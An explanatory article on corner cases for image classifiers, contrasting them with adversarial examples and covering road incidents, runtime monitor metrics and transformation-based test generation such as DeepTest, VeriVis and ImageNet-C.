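# Real-world corner cases for image classifiers: how they are generated and how they are detected at runtime

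## What a corner case is and how it differs from an adversarial example

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "handwritten 7". Most are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Developers measure a network's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that were not used in training. A network with excellent accuracy on the test set can still fail on an ordinary photograph that is too bright, tilted or foggy, or that shows an object for which the list has no label. Engineers call such inputs corner cases. Researchers try to generate corner cases before a classifier goes into use, so that testing reveals its faults, and to detect them while it runs, so that a person or another component can take over. A component that checks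 each input or prediction while the classifier runs, and can reject it, is called a runtime monitor.

Researchers often discuss corner cases together with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make the classifier misclassify them. The two have different causes, and a method that works against one may do little against the other.

### From pixels to a confidence

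A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as a list $x$ of 784 numbers, one brightness per pixel. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. Each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one: $h_1 = f_1(x)$, then $h_2 = f_2(h_1)$, and so on. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for an image are the image's internal features. Features in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to larger patterns such as a wheel or an ear.

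The last layer combines the final features into one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction, and that largest value is the classifier's confidence.

A classifier can assign a confidence of 0.98 to an unfamiliar sort of picture, because softmax compares the classes only with one another. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first of three classes a confidence of about 0.976, and scores of −5, −9 and −10 give exactly the same figure, because a constant added to every score cancels out. The confidence therefore does not reflect the overall level of the scores, which might have helped to identify a strange picture. Doubling the first set of scores to 10, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.9996. Since the last layer is linear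 apart from a constant, a feature vector twice as long as those in training has roughly that effect, so an input can receive a higher confidence because it lies far from the training data.

Softmax estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the picture, assuming that one of the $K$ labels applies. Familiarity depends on $P(x)$, the probability of such a picture appearing in the training data. The usual training loss, $-\log p_y$ for the correct label $y$, has no term for $P(x)$. A cat-and-dog classifier given a photograph of a kettle must still assign cat and dog probabilities that sum to one.

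Low confidence is still a useful warning. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) lists a fixed threshold on the softmax values as the baseline detection method. But high confidence does not show that an input is familiar, so much of the work on monitors uses the classifier's internal features instead.

### Corner cases and their kinds

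The term comes from engineering. If a device has $n$ operating parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum, an edge case has one parameter at its limit, while a corner case has several at their limits at once. Setting every parameter to its minimum or maximum gives $2^n$ corners, or 1,024 for ten parameters. For example, a loudspeaker has a corner-case fault if it distorts only at full volume, with the bass turned up, in humid air. Testers miss such faults because the device passes when each setting is tested alone, and there are too many combinations to try.

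People who test neural networks use the term more loosely. They call a photograph tilted by 40 degrees a corner case, even though only one of its parameters is extreme. In this sense, a corner case is a rare or unusual input that can arise in normal use, without an attacker, and on which the classifier is liable to fail. Both rarity and a risk of failure are required, because many odd photographs cause no difficulty, and a classifier that fails on common inputs is just a poor classifier.

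An ordinary test set is poorly suited to finding corner cases. If a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 pictures, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no instance of it. If the set contains one instance, a classifier that always fails under that condition loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of standard practice and argue that gathering more data at random is a poor remedy, because the space of possible inputs is so large that even an enormous effort can miss many corner cases.

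Machine-learning researchers describe unfamiliarity by reference to the source of the data. An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training set, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not. Corner case and OOD overlap without being synonyms. A rare lighting condition may appear a few times in the training set and still defeat the classifier, while a picture from a new camera may be OOD and perfectly easy. (Some researchers doubt that OOD is well defined at all, which matters when one asks if flagging unfamiliar inputs catches errors.)

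Corner cases for a classifier fall roughly into three kinds. The first is covariate shift, a change in how images look while the classes and the correct labels stay the same, such as when the images show snow, dusk or an unfamiliar country, or come from a tilted camera. Formally, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Even a subtle shift can lower accuracy. Researchers built ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure again, without adding effects such as fog or camera faults. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports that accuracy on the new test set dropped by roughly 11 to 14% across many network designs, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

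The second kind is sensor noise and sensor failure. Breitenstein and colleagues give examples such as dead pixels after a camera has fallen, a leaf stuck to the windscreen, and the glare at the end of a tunnel on a sunny day. Mathematically, most of these are also covariate shifts, but the cause is in the camera or in front of its lens. A severe failure can also leave an image with no correct label, as when the frame is completely white.

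The third type is novel classes, which are objects that belong to none of the classes the classifier can name, such as a bear in a residential street. More accurate classification does not help because every available label is wrong, so the only correct response is to reject the input.

### Two different searches

Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). The usual formulation is a search. Given a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$ that returns a label, find a perturbation $\delta$ such that

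$$f(x + \delta) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change. For the common choice $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single pixel, and a typical bound $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Each pixel can change independently within this bound. An attacker who can inspect the network chooses all the pixel changes together using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.

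The natural problem has a different shape. Let $T_\theta$ be a transformation with a few physical parameters $\theta$, such as an angle or a change in brightness, and let $\Theta$ be the range that could plausibly occur. A tester can look for any failure,

$$\text{find } \theta \in \Theta \text{ such that } f(T_\theta(x)) \neq y$$

or can draw $\theta$ at random from the conditions expected in use and count how often the classifier fails. Only the second approach estimates a failure rate.

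These searches differ enormously in size. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 image of a digit can change by one brightness level, there are at least $2^{784}$ possible images, a number with 237 digits. Rotation has only one parameter, and because pixels sit on a grid, many nearby angles produce the same image. Pei and colleagues use this to check rotations exhaustively. They need to test at most as many angles as the cube of the number of pixels, which is about 480 million for the same image, a large but manageable number.

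The norm of a change is also a poor predictor of how much a person notices it. Raising every pixel's brightness by 20% of the range is a change of 0.2, more than six times the usual adversarial bound, yet the result looks like the same scene on a sunnier day. A slight rotation can turn individual pixels at the border of an object from black to white, which is close to the largest change possible. Pei and colleagues criticise adversarial search because it considers only minimal noise, leaves out realistic changes such as lighting, and stops at the easiest failures.

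| | Corner case | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Weather, light, viewpoint, camera or an unfamiliar object | A person or algorithm that alters the input |
| Intent | None | To cause an error |
| Size of change | Often large in pixel terms and plain to a person | Usually within a small bound, often invisible |
| Structure | A few physical parameters, or one new object | Many separate pixel changes fitted to the model |
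| Frequency | Depends on the environment | Depends on attackers; random noise of equal size seldom works |
| Correct label | Usually survives; for a novel class it is not on the list | Survives, because the change is small |
| What a detector can use | Features unlike those of training images | Fragile predictions and traces of the optimisation |

The original label of an adversarial example almost always stays correct, since a change too small to see cannot turn a cat into a dog. Natural transformations can change what an image shows, so testers have to check that the label still applies, or they will report correct answers as errors. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and a street scene with enough fog added shows nothing.

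An adversarial perturbation is often fragile. It was tuned to one model, and slightly blurring the image or rounding its pixel values may restore the right prediction, so a detector can compare the predictions before and after. This test is less useful for a foggy photograph, because the classifier will probably repeat its mistake after a slight blur. A monitor can instead look for a set of internal features that training images seldom produce. However, an attacker who knows about the detector can search for a perturbation that fools both it and the classifier, whereas fog does not change in response to a detector. A detector that works well on corner cases may therefore offer no security against an attacker, and one that works well against attacks may not detect corner cases.

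### Cases that blur the line

Some inputs have features of both corner cases and adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier handles a picture rotated by every whole-degree angle from −30 to 30 except 17. Random sampling finds a failure rate of about one in 61, while a worst-case search finds the bad angle and counts the picture as a failure. The rotated image is natural, but the search used the model to select it, as an attack would. Both measures are valid. Random sampling estimates how often a careless photographer will encounter the failure, and the worst-case search shows whether an opponent could cause it. Reporting the worst-case result as the ordinary failure rate overstates how often the classifier will fail in normal use.

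Physical attacks can resemble corner cases. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), put black and white stickers on a stop sign and caused a classifier to classify it as a different sign. The stickers are large and visible, and the picture comes straight from the camera, but this is an adversarial example because someone designed the stickers to cause the error. Graffiti that happened to have the same effect would be a corner case, and a monitor that has only the image could not distinguish the two.

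ImageNet-A is a set of about 7,500 natural photographs that its makers selected because a standard classifier got them wrong. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* files it under "natural adversarial", a somewhat confusing label, since no one tampered with the pictures or meant harm. Their origin makes them corner cases. Because the images were chosen for causing errors, accuracy on ImageNet-A is a poor measure of how often a classifier fails in use. The set is better suited to comparing models, though even then it is biased against any model that resembles the one used to select the images.

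### Does protection against one carry over to the other?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small perturbations. It repeatedly searches for a harmful $\delta$ within the bound and trains the network to label the perturbed image correctly. The evidence mostly suggests that this does not help with natural shifts, as it should if it taught the network to rely on sturdier features in general.

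In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that models robust to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, often had little or no added robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Dong Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more robust to synthetic noise and blur but less robust to synthetic fog and contrast changes. They attribute this to the networks relying less on fine detail and more on broad, smooth patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

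Adversarial training may also directly reduce robustness to natural changes in images. Mazda Moayeri and colleagues, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), showed that it can increase a model's dependence on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object, so that a change of background harms performance more. This effect appeared for the $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ norms, but for $p = \infty$ only when the spurious features were larger in scale than the genuine ones.

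OODRobustBench, a 2024 benchmark with 23 natural shifts, tests how well adversarially trained models resist attacks on shifted images, and it shows that their resistance falls severely outside the training distribution. These results are not very surprising given the geometry above, because a brightness change of 0.2 lies outside a bound of 8/255, so the training never covered it. Adversarial training does help with some kinds of noise in natural images, but a developer worried about fog still needs to test on foggy images.

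### Failures on the road

The usual example of a corner case in the literature is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, although the official record fits that description less well than one would expect. A Tesla Model S, travelling at 74 mph under the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit the side of a trailer that was crossing the highway. The automatic emergency braking did not activate. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2016), Tesla attributed the crash to poor contrast, saying that neither the driver nor Autopilot detected the white side of the trailer against the bright sky. Pei and colleagues repeat this explanation in their argument for corner-case testing. If it is right, the crash was an example of covariate shift, because the vehicle was of a known type but appeared in unfavourable light.

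The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave a different account in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). It said the camera system classified targets using a large dataset of vehicles photographed from behind, in which the side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target. Braking also required the camera and the radar to agree, and the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The trailer therefore seems more like a novel class than a lighting problem, and a darker sky might have made no difference. In track tests after the crash, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path.

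NHTSA found no defect, because emergency braking systems of that generation were not meant to handle crossing traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, likewise concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The crash illustrates how a gap in training data can matter, but it is weak evidence that a classifier's mistake alone caused the death.

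A filing from July 2026 comes closer to naming perception as a cause. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the software wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In six events in Phoenix that April, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Cones and signs are familiar objects, so this was probably closer to a corner case in the old engineering sense, an unusual combination of ordinary things. The remedy improved recognition and also made the cars slow down when they detect that they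 may be in a construction zone.

The "and/or" is ambiguous, however, as is the record of Waymo's earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes those collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, so neither record is evidence about an image classifier alone.

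The most relevant case for runtime monitoring is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The system contains a component that should notice when visibility has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect the impairment, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the component might have affected three of the nine crashes. Glare is a very ordinary corner case, and the alleged fault lies in the monitor as well as in the perception it monitors. By mid-2026, NHTSA was still investigating and had not determined whether there was a defect. In July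 2026, it asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how the system identifies an obscured view, how long it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor usually computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. An alarm on a corner case is a true alarm, and an alarm on an acceptable input is a false alarm. Three ratios follow:

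- Recall is the share of corner cases that the monitor flags. It also goes by the name of true positive rate.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true.

Precision depends on how common corner cases are. If 100 of 10,000 images are corner cases, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 15%. If only 10 of the images are corner cases, the same monitor's precision drops below 2%. With 100 corner cases, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 90%. When corner cases are rare, the false alarm rate therefore has to be very low before an operator will take alarms seriously.

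Lowering $t$ raises both recall and the false alarm rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate for every possible $t$ and report the area under the curve, the AUC (many papers write AUROC). The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random bad input a higher score than a random good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give good inputs higher scores than bad ones. Because the AUC does not depend on how rare bad inputs are, a detector can have an excellent AUC but very low precision at a practical threshold. Papers often also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%, though they differ on which group counts as positive.

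All of these numbers depend on how the experimenter defines "bad". An experimenter may count every foggy image as bad, or only the images that the classifier gets wrong. The same scores can give very different AUCs under the two definitions.

### Listing scenarios or measuring the training data

That decision also separates the two main ways of defining corner cases in automated driving, the field where most of the work on definitions has been done. One approach lists scenarios. Breitenstein and colleagues adopt Bolte and colleagues' earlier definition of a corner case as a non-predictable relevant object or class in a relevant location. Read strictly, this definition excludes glare and snow, which are not objects. Breitenstein and colleagues' own classification is wider and has five levels, ordered from easiest to hardest to detect in theory.

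| Level | What is unusual | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values from the sensor | Dead pixels; overexposure at a tunnel exit |
| Domain | The general appearance of the world | Heavy snow; a drive from the city into the country |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in the street |
| Scene | The number or place of known things | A demonstration; a fallen tree on the road |
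| Scenario | A pattern over time | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

The scheme is practical. Its examples are meant almost as instructions for people who record test data, and it links each level to suitable detection methods. However, the list does not refer to what a particular model has learned.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to this omission. Their best example is the traffic jam, which scenario lists, including that of Breitenstein and colleagues, treat as an anomaly because it contains known objects in unusual numbers. Yet existing systems from BMW and Daimler that drive without constant human supervision operate only in traffic jams, so an empty road would be the unusual input for them.

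Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data instead. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of images and labels in the training set $D$. A new image $\tilde{x}$ with label $\tilde{y}$ is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$$

They then distinguish two types. In a covariate corner case, the whole image is improbable but its label is well represented ($P_D(\tilde{x}) \approx 0$ and $P_D(\tilde{y}) > 0$). In a semantic corner case, the label and some local part of the image are improbable, but the image as a whole looks normal. The older scheme's pixel and domain levels fall under the covariate type, and its object and scene levels largely fall under the semantic type. Part of the scenario level fits neither type. For example, a child who may run out from behind a parked car is a danger even if the training set is full of parked cars, and no single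 image contains the information needed to recognize that danger.

Under the stricter definition, a corner case can stop being one. Fog, for example, no longer counts once foggy images are added to the training set. This suggests a remedy, which is to collect or synthesise the missing data. But if the network still fails in fog after such training, the failure is not a corner case by this definition, even though the car that depends on the network is no safer. The looser definition still covers the failure because it includes inputs on which the network is liable to fail.

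The condition is also too easy to meet if taken literally. The empirical distribution of a finite training set puts all its weight on the training images, so every new photograph has probability zero. A usable test has to define how close to the training images is close enough, and Schmidt and colleagues use a network's internal features for this. They average the features over each picture, fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the averages from the training images, and score a new picture by its density under that mixture. A second version uses the distance to the 50th nearest training image. Whether a picture counts as rare therefore depends on one network's features as well as on the data.

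Schmidt and colleagues tested this on segmentation networks, which label every pixel rather than the whole picture, trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. With the Gaussian mixture, the AUC was 0.998 for images from Indian roads and 0.999 for a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night. These figures probably overstate the method's performance, since a different dataset usually means a different camera too. Schmidt and colleagues suspect a camera effect behind the slightly lower result, 0.991, on Cityscapes images with added rain. By comparison, the uncertainty of one network, U3HS, averaged over the picture, gave an AUC of only 0.095 on the Indian roads. In about nine out of ten pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, the network was less uncertain about the unfamiliar one. Segmentation networks can therefore also be more confident on unfamiliar images, even with a measure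 of uncertainty more elaborate than softmax.

Fog was the difficult case. The table covers artificial fog at three densities and includes the segmentation quality of a second network, P2F, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

| Fog density | AUC of the detector | FPR@95 | Segmentation quality (P2F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 84% | 75.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 45% | 73.6 |
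| 0.02 | 0.985 | 7% | 68.5 |

Light fog was hard to detect and did little harm, while dense fog was easier to detect and did more. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the detector mainly misses changes that do little harm. They report strong correlations between detection and damage, but these rest on three densities of a single kind of fog. The results for failed pixels are less reassuring. Detection improved steadily as a white patch grew, but Schmidt and colleagues left out patches below 0.7% of the image area because the detector did not catch them reliably, and a patch that small could still cover a distant traffic light.

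They also combined two unusual conditions by adding fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. Light fog raised U3HS's FPR@95 for the obstacles from 26% to 45%, while P2F's stayed at about 16%. The same foggy scenes were therefore a corner case, in the loudspeaker sense, for U3HS but not for P2F.

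## Generating corner cases by transforming real images

The simplest way to make a corner case is to take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and make it brighter, darker or more tilted until the classifier's label changes. The method relies on label-preserving transformations, which are changes that leave the image's correct label the same, such as rotating a photograph of a cat by ten degrees. The tester already knows what the original photograph shows, so nobody has to label the new version.

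### Changing pixel values and moving pixels

Brightness, contrast and colour inversion act on each pixel separately. Let $v$ be a pixel's value, from 0 for black to 255 for white.

$$\text{brightness: } v' = v + \beta \qquad \text{contrast: } v' = \alpha v \qquad \text{inversion: } v' = 255 - v$$

The software rounds the result and clips it to the range 0 to 255, which can destroy information. With a gain $\alpha$ of 3, every pixel above 85 becomes white, so a pale face may merge with the pale wall behind it. Inversion has no parameter, so it gives only one new image per original. It makes sense for handwritten digits, since people write with chalk as well as ink, but not for street scenes, because ordinary cameras don't produce negatives.

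Rotation, shear, scaling and translation move pixels instead of changing their values. All four are affine, meaning that straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. A 2-by-3 matrix takes the position $(x, y)$ to a new position $(x', y')$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} a & b & t_x \\ c & d & t_y \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

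| Transformation | Matrix | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $\begin{bmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi & 0 \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | Angle $\varphi$ |
| Shear | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & s_x & 0 \\ s_y & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | Slant along each axis |
| Scaling | $\begin{bmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | Factor along each axis |
| Translation | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{bmatrix}$ | Shift along each axis |

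Take a pixel ten columns to the right of the centre, at position (10, 0), and rotate the picture by 30 degrees. The cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.866 and the sine is 0.5, so

$$x' = 0.866 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0 = 8.66, \qquad y' = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.866 \times 0 = 5$$

The nearest whole-number position is (9, 5). Image rows are usually numbered from the top down, so the pixel has moved down and the picture has turned clockwise.

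Image software usually measures positions from the top left corner, so the same matrix would rotate the picture around that corner and move part of it out of the frame. Rotating the picture about its centre requires a suitable third column, which is about (8.56, −4.94) for a 28-by-28 image rotated by 30 degrees. The rotation also leaves empty areas at the corners, which programs often fill with black. This fill blends in around a white digit on a black background, but around a tilted photograph it produces dark triangles, and the classifier may fail because of the triangles rather than the tilt.

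### Searching the settings

A search for failures then goes as follows:

1. Collect labelled images that the classifier gets right. An image that it already gets wrong cannot show what harm the transformation does.
2. For each parameter, choose a range that a camera in normal use could produce.
3. Divide the range into steps, apply every setting to every image, and run the classifier on the results.
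4. Record each setting that turns a right answer into a wrong one.
5. Combine transformations and repeat, since a tilted camera may also be in poor light.

*DeepTest* (2017), by Yuchi Tian and colleagues, applied the idea to networks that steer cars. Its grid includes rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3, brightness increases from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and contrast gains from 1.2 to 3.0. Applying seven transformations to 1,000 photographs produced 70,000 new images. Some of the ranges seem too wide for a camera fixed to a car. The strongest scaling enlarges the scene sixfold, and the strongest shear slants a vertical post by 45 degrees.

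Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, plotted which blur and brightness settings caused errors in MobileNet, a small image classifier. Nearly every blur setting beyond a certain strength caused errors, but the brightness values that did so followed no obvious pattern. A classifier can therefore fail at one brightness, classify the image correctly at a higher one and fail again at a still higher one. This means that the first failure doesn't necessarily mark the classifier's limit, and that testing only widely spaced values can miss failures between them.

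Images also differ in how easily a transformation causes a network to misclassify them. *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (Tian, 2021) gives an example with two bird photographs and one well-trained network. The network labelled the first bird correctly when upright, but labelled it an airplane when rotated by +6 degrees, a cat at +24 and a dog at −9. It labelled the second bird correctly at all of these angles. The project behind this example, *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020), tried to identify weak images, like the first, in advance. For classifiers it used only rotation and translation, so an image that passed could still be misclassified when the lighting changed.

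Ten settings for each of seven transformations give 70 ways to change an image with a single transformation, but ten million ways to apply all seven together. The order of the transformations also affects the result. A pixel value of 50 becomes 200 if the program adds 50 and then doubles the result, but 150 if it doubles the value first and then adds 50. *DeepEvolution* (2019), another testing method, applies the changes to pixel values first and then each affine change once. *DeepTest* tries random pairs of transformations and favours those that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive.

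In *DCT*, Wang, Ge and colleagues drew random chains from a set of six transformations. Chains of two exposed 1,017 errors in one ImageNet classifier, and chains of five exposed 2,645. In one digit classifier, the count rose from 348 to 1,476. Longer chains would be expected to expose more errors, if only because they usually distort the image more.

Two changes that are harmless alone may cause an error together. Pei and colleagues found that combined transformations produced more failures than the product of the separate counts, and they inferred that combining creates new failures. It probably does, but this comparison is weak evidence because the total can exceed the product without any new failures. Suppose that 20 of 200 brightness settings and 40 of 400 shifts each cause an error on their own. The product is 800. If these settings still cause errors in every combination, 15,200 pairs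 will fail, all predictable from the single tests. A better measure would count only the failing pairs in which neither change causes an error alone.

Weibin Wu and colleagues used this kind of generator in *Deep Validation* (2019) to test a detector that checks a network's internal features. They changed the brightness and contrast of real labelled images, inverted colours and applied affine transformations, looking for settings that made the classifier fail. The resulting test set gives a monitor many errors to detect but, like ImageNet-A, can't be used to estimate how often those errors would occur in use. It may also overstate how well the monitor works, because a strongly distorted image is usually easier to recognise as unfamiliar than one distorted just enough to cause an error.

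### When the original label stops being right

A test oracle is the standard for judging whether the classifier's answer on a generated image is right. In this method, the oracle is the original image's label, which requires no new labeling but is correct only if the transformation preserves the image's class. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and at some angles in between, people would disagree about the digit. The safe range of rotation depends on the class, since a 0 or an 8 is still the same digit after 180 degrees.

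Darkening an image can remove the information needed to classify it. If the brightest pixel in an underexposed photograph has a value of 100, a brightness change of −100, which is within the range Pei and colleagues tested, turns the whole picture black. Two such photographs, one of a dog and one of a bus, would become the same black image, so no classifier could label both correctly.

*DeepEvolution* tries to catch invalid images with the structural similarity index, which compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two pictures. The index should catch the black photograph. But because it compares corresponding positions, shifting an image by a few pixels can lower the score sharply without changing the label. Adding a few pixels to close the gaps in a 3 makes it an 8 but may hardly affect the score. A person still needs to check doubtful cases.

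Other oracles don't need labels. Pei and colleagues compare the classifier's answer on the transformed image with its answer on the original. This measures stability rather than correctness, so a classifier that is wrong on the original and right on the transformed image counts as failing. Wang and colleagues compare the answers of several networks. In their examples, the networks agreed on images of a great white shark and a screw, but after the images were transformed, one network answered "hammerhead" and "nail". When networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, but this oracle misses any mistake that all the networks share.

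### DeepTest and the steering angle

A steering network returns an angle rather than a label, and several slightly different angles may be safe. *DeepTest* therefore uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should be related. Fog should not change the direction in which the car needs to go, so the angle for the foggy image should stay close to the angle that the human driver chose. Let $\hat{\theta}_i$ be the human's angle for image $i$ and $\theta_{ti}$ the network's angle after transformation $t$. The test passes if

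$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. For Chauffeur, one of the three networks tested, the mean squared error was 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With $\lambda = 5$, an angle can therefore differ from the human's by nearly 14 degrees before it counts as an error.

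The number of errors depends heavily on this choice:

| $\lambda$ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

*DeepTest* reports 6,339 errors at $\lambda = 5$, including 820 from the search for combinations. Tian and colleagues checked all the errors by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false. But 4,112 of the errors came from a single network, Rambo, in fog. These look more like repeated findings of one serious weakness than separate faults.

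The counts in the column for simple transformations are also filtered. A large rotation may change the correct steering angle, so *DeepTest* counts errors for a setting only if the network's average error under that setting stays close to its average on the original images (within 0.03 in the table). This removes many false errors, but it also removes any setting under which the network fails on most images, which is the kind of fault a tester would most like to find. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog or rain, which may partly explain why those counts are so much higher.

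Retraining on some of the generated images reduced one network's mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and slightly improved its results on the original images. However, the test images had the same artificial fog and rain as the new training images, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real weather.

### Checking every setting in a range

A grid can miss failures between its steps. Pei and colleagues avoid this with VeriVis, a tool that tries every distinct image a transformation can produce within a range. Pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, so adding 10.2 to a pixel gives the same result as adding 10, and brightness has at most 511 distinct settings, from −255 to 255. For rotation, VeriVis follows each pixel around its circle and calculates the angles at which its rounded position changes. It then combines the angles for all the pixels,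 and the image stays the same between each angle and the next. The number of angles grows at most with the square of the number of pixels, a tighter limit than the cubic one that covers all the transformations. This assumes that each rotated pixel keeps its old value. Software that blends neighbouring pixels would produce many more distinct images.

The results below are for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier that takes 224-by-224-pixel images. The failure rates are averages over ten photographs, where a failure is any change in the predicted label.

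| Transformation | Range | Settings checked | Settings that failed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 21% | 5 seconds |
| Translation | Up to 10 pixels | 400 | 12% | 9 seconds |
| Contrast | Gain of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 11% | 4 minutes |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 27% | 12 minutes |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 25% | 31 minutes |

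Ten photographs are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. For shear, the average number of failures was about 61,600 for VGG-19 and 10 for MobileNet, and one or two unstable photographs may account for most of that difference. Still, the tool found failures in all 15 systems tested, including five commercial services.

Complete checking requires a narrow range. Two degrees is a slight tilt, whereas the grid in *DeepTest* goes up to 30. On average, about 32% of images passed. In a larger check of MobileNet on 100,000 photographs, between 28% and 35% passed, depending on the transformation. When an image passes, the guarantee covers only that image, that transformation and that range, so however many images pass, a developer has no guarantee for new photographs from the camera.

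### A standard set of corruptions

Testers who choose their own transformations and ranges cannot easily compare results. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, addressed this with ImageNet-C, a fixed set of damaged ImageNet photographs. It has 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each:

| Group | Corruptions |
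|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the transformations imitate the effect of a physical cause. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and motion blur can appear when the camera moves quickly. The benchmark measures average performance over these conditions and does not search for the worst setting for a particular network.

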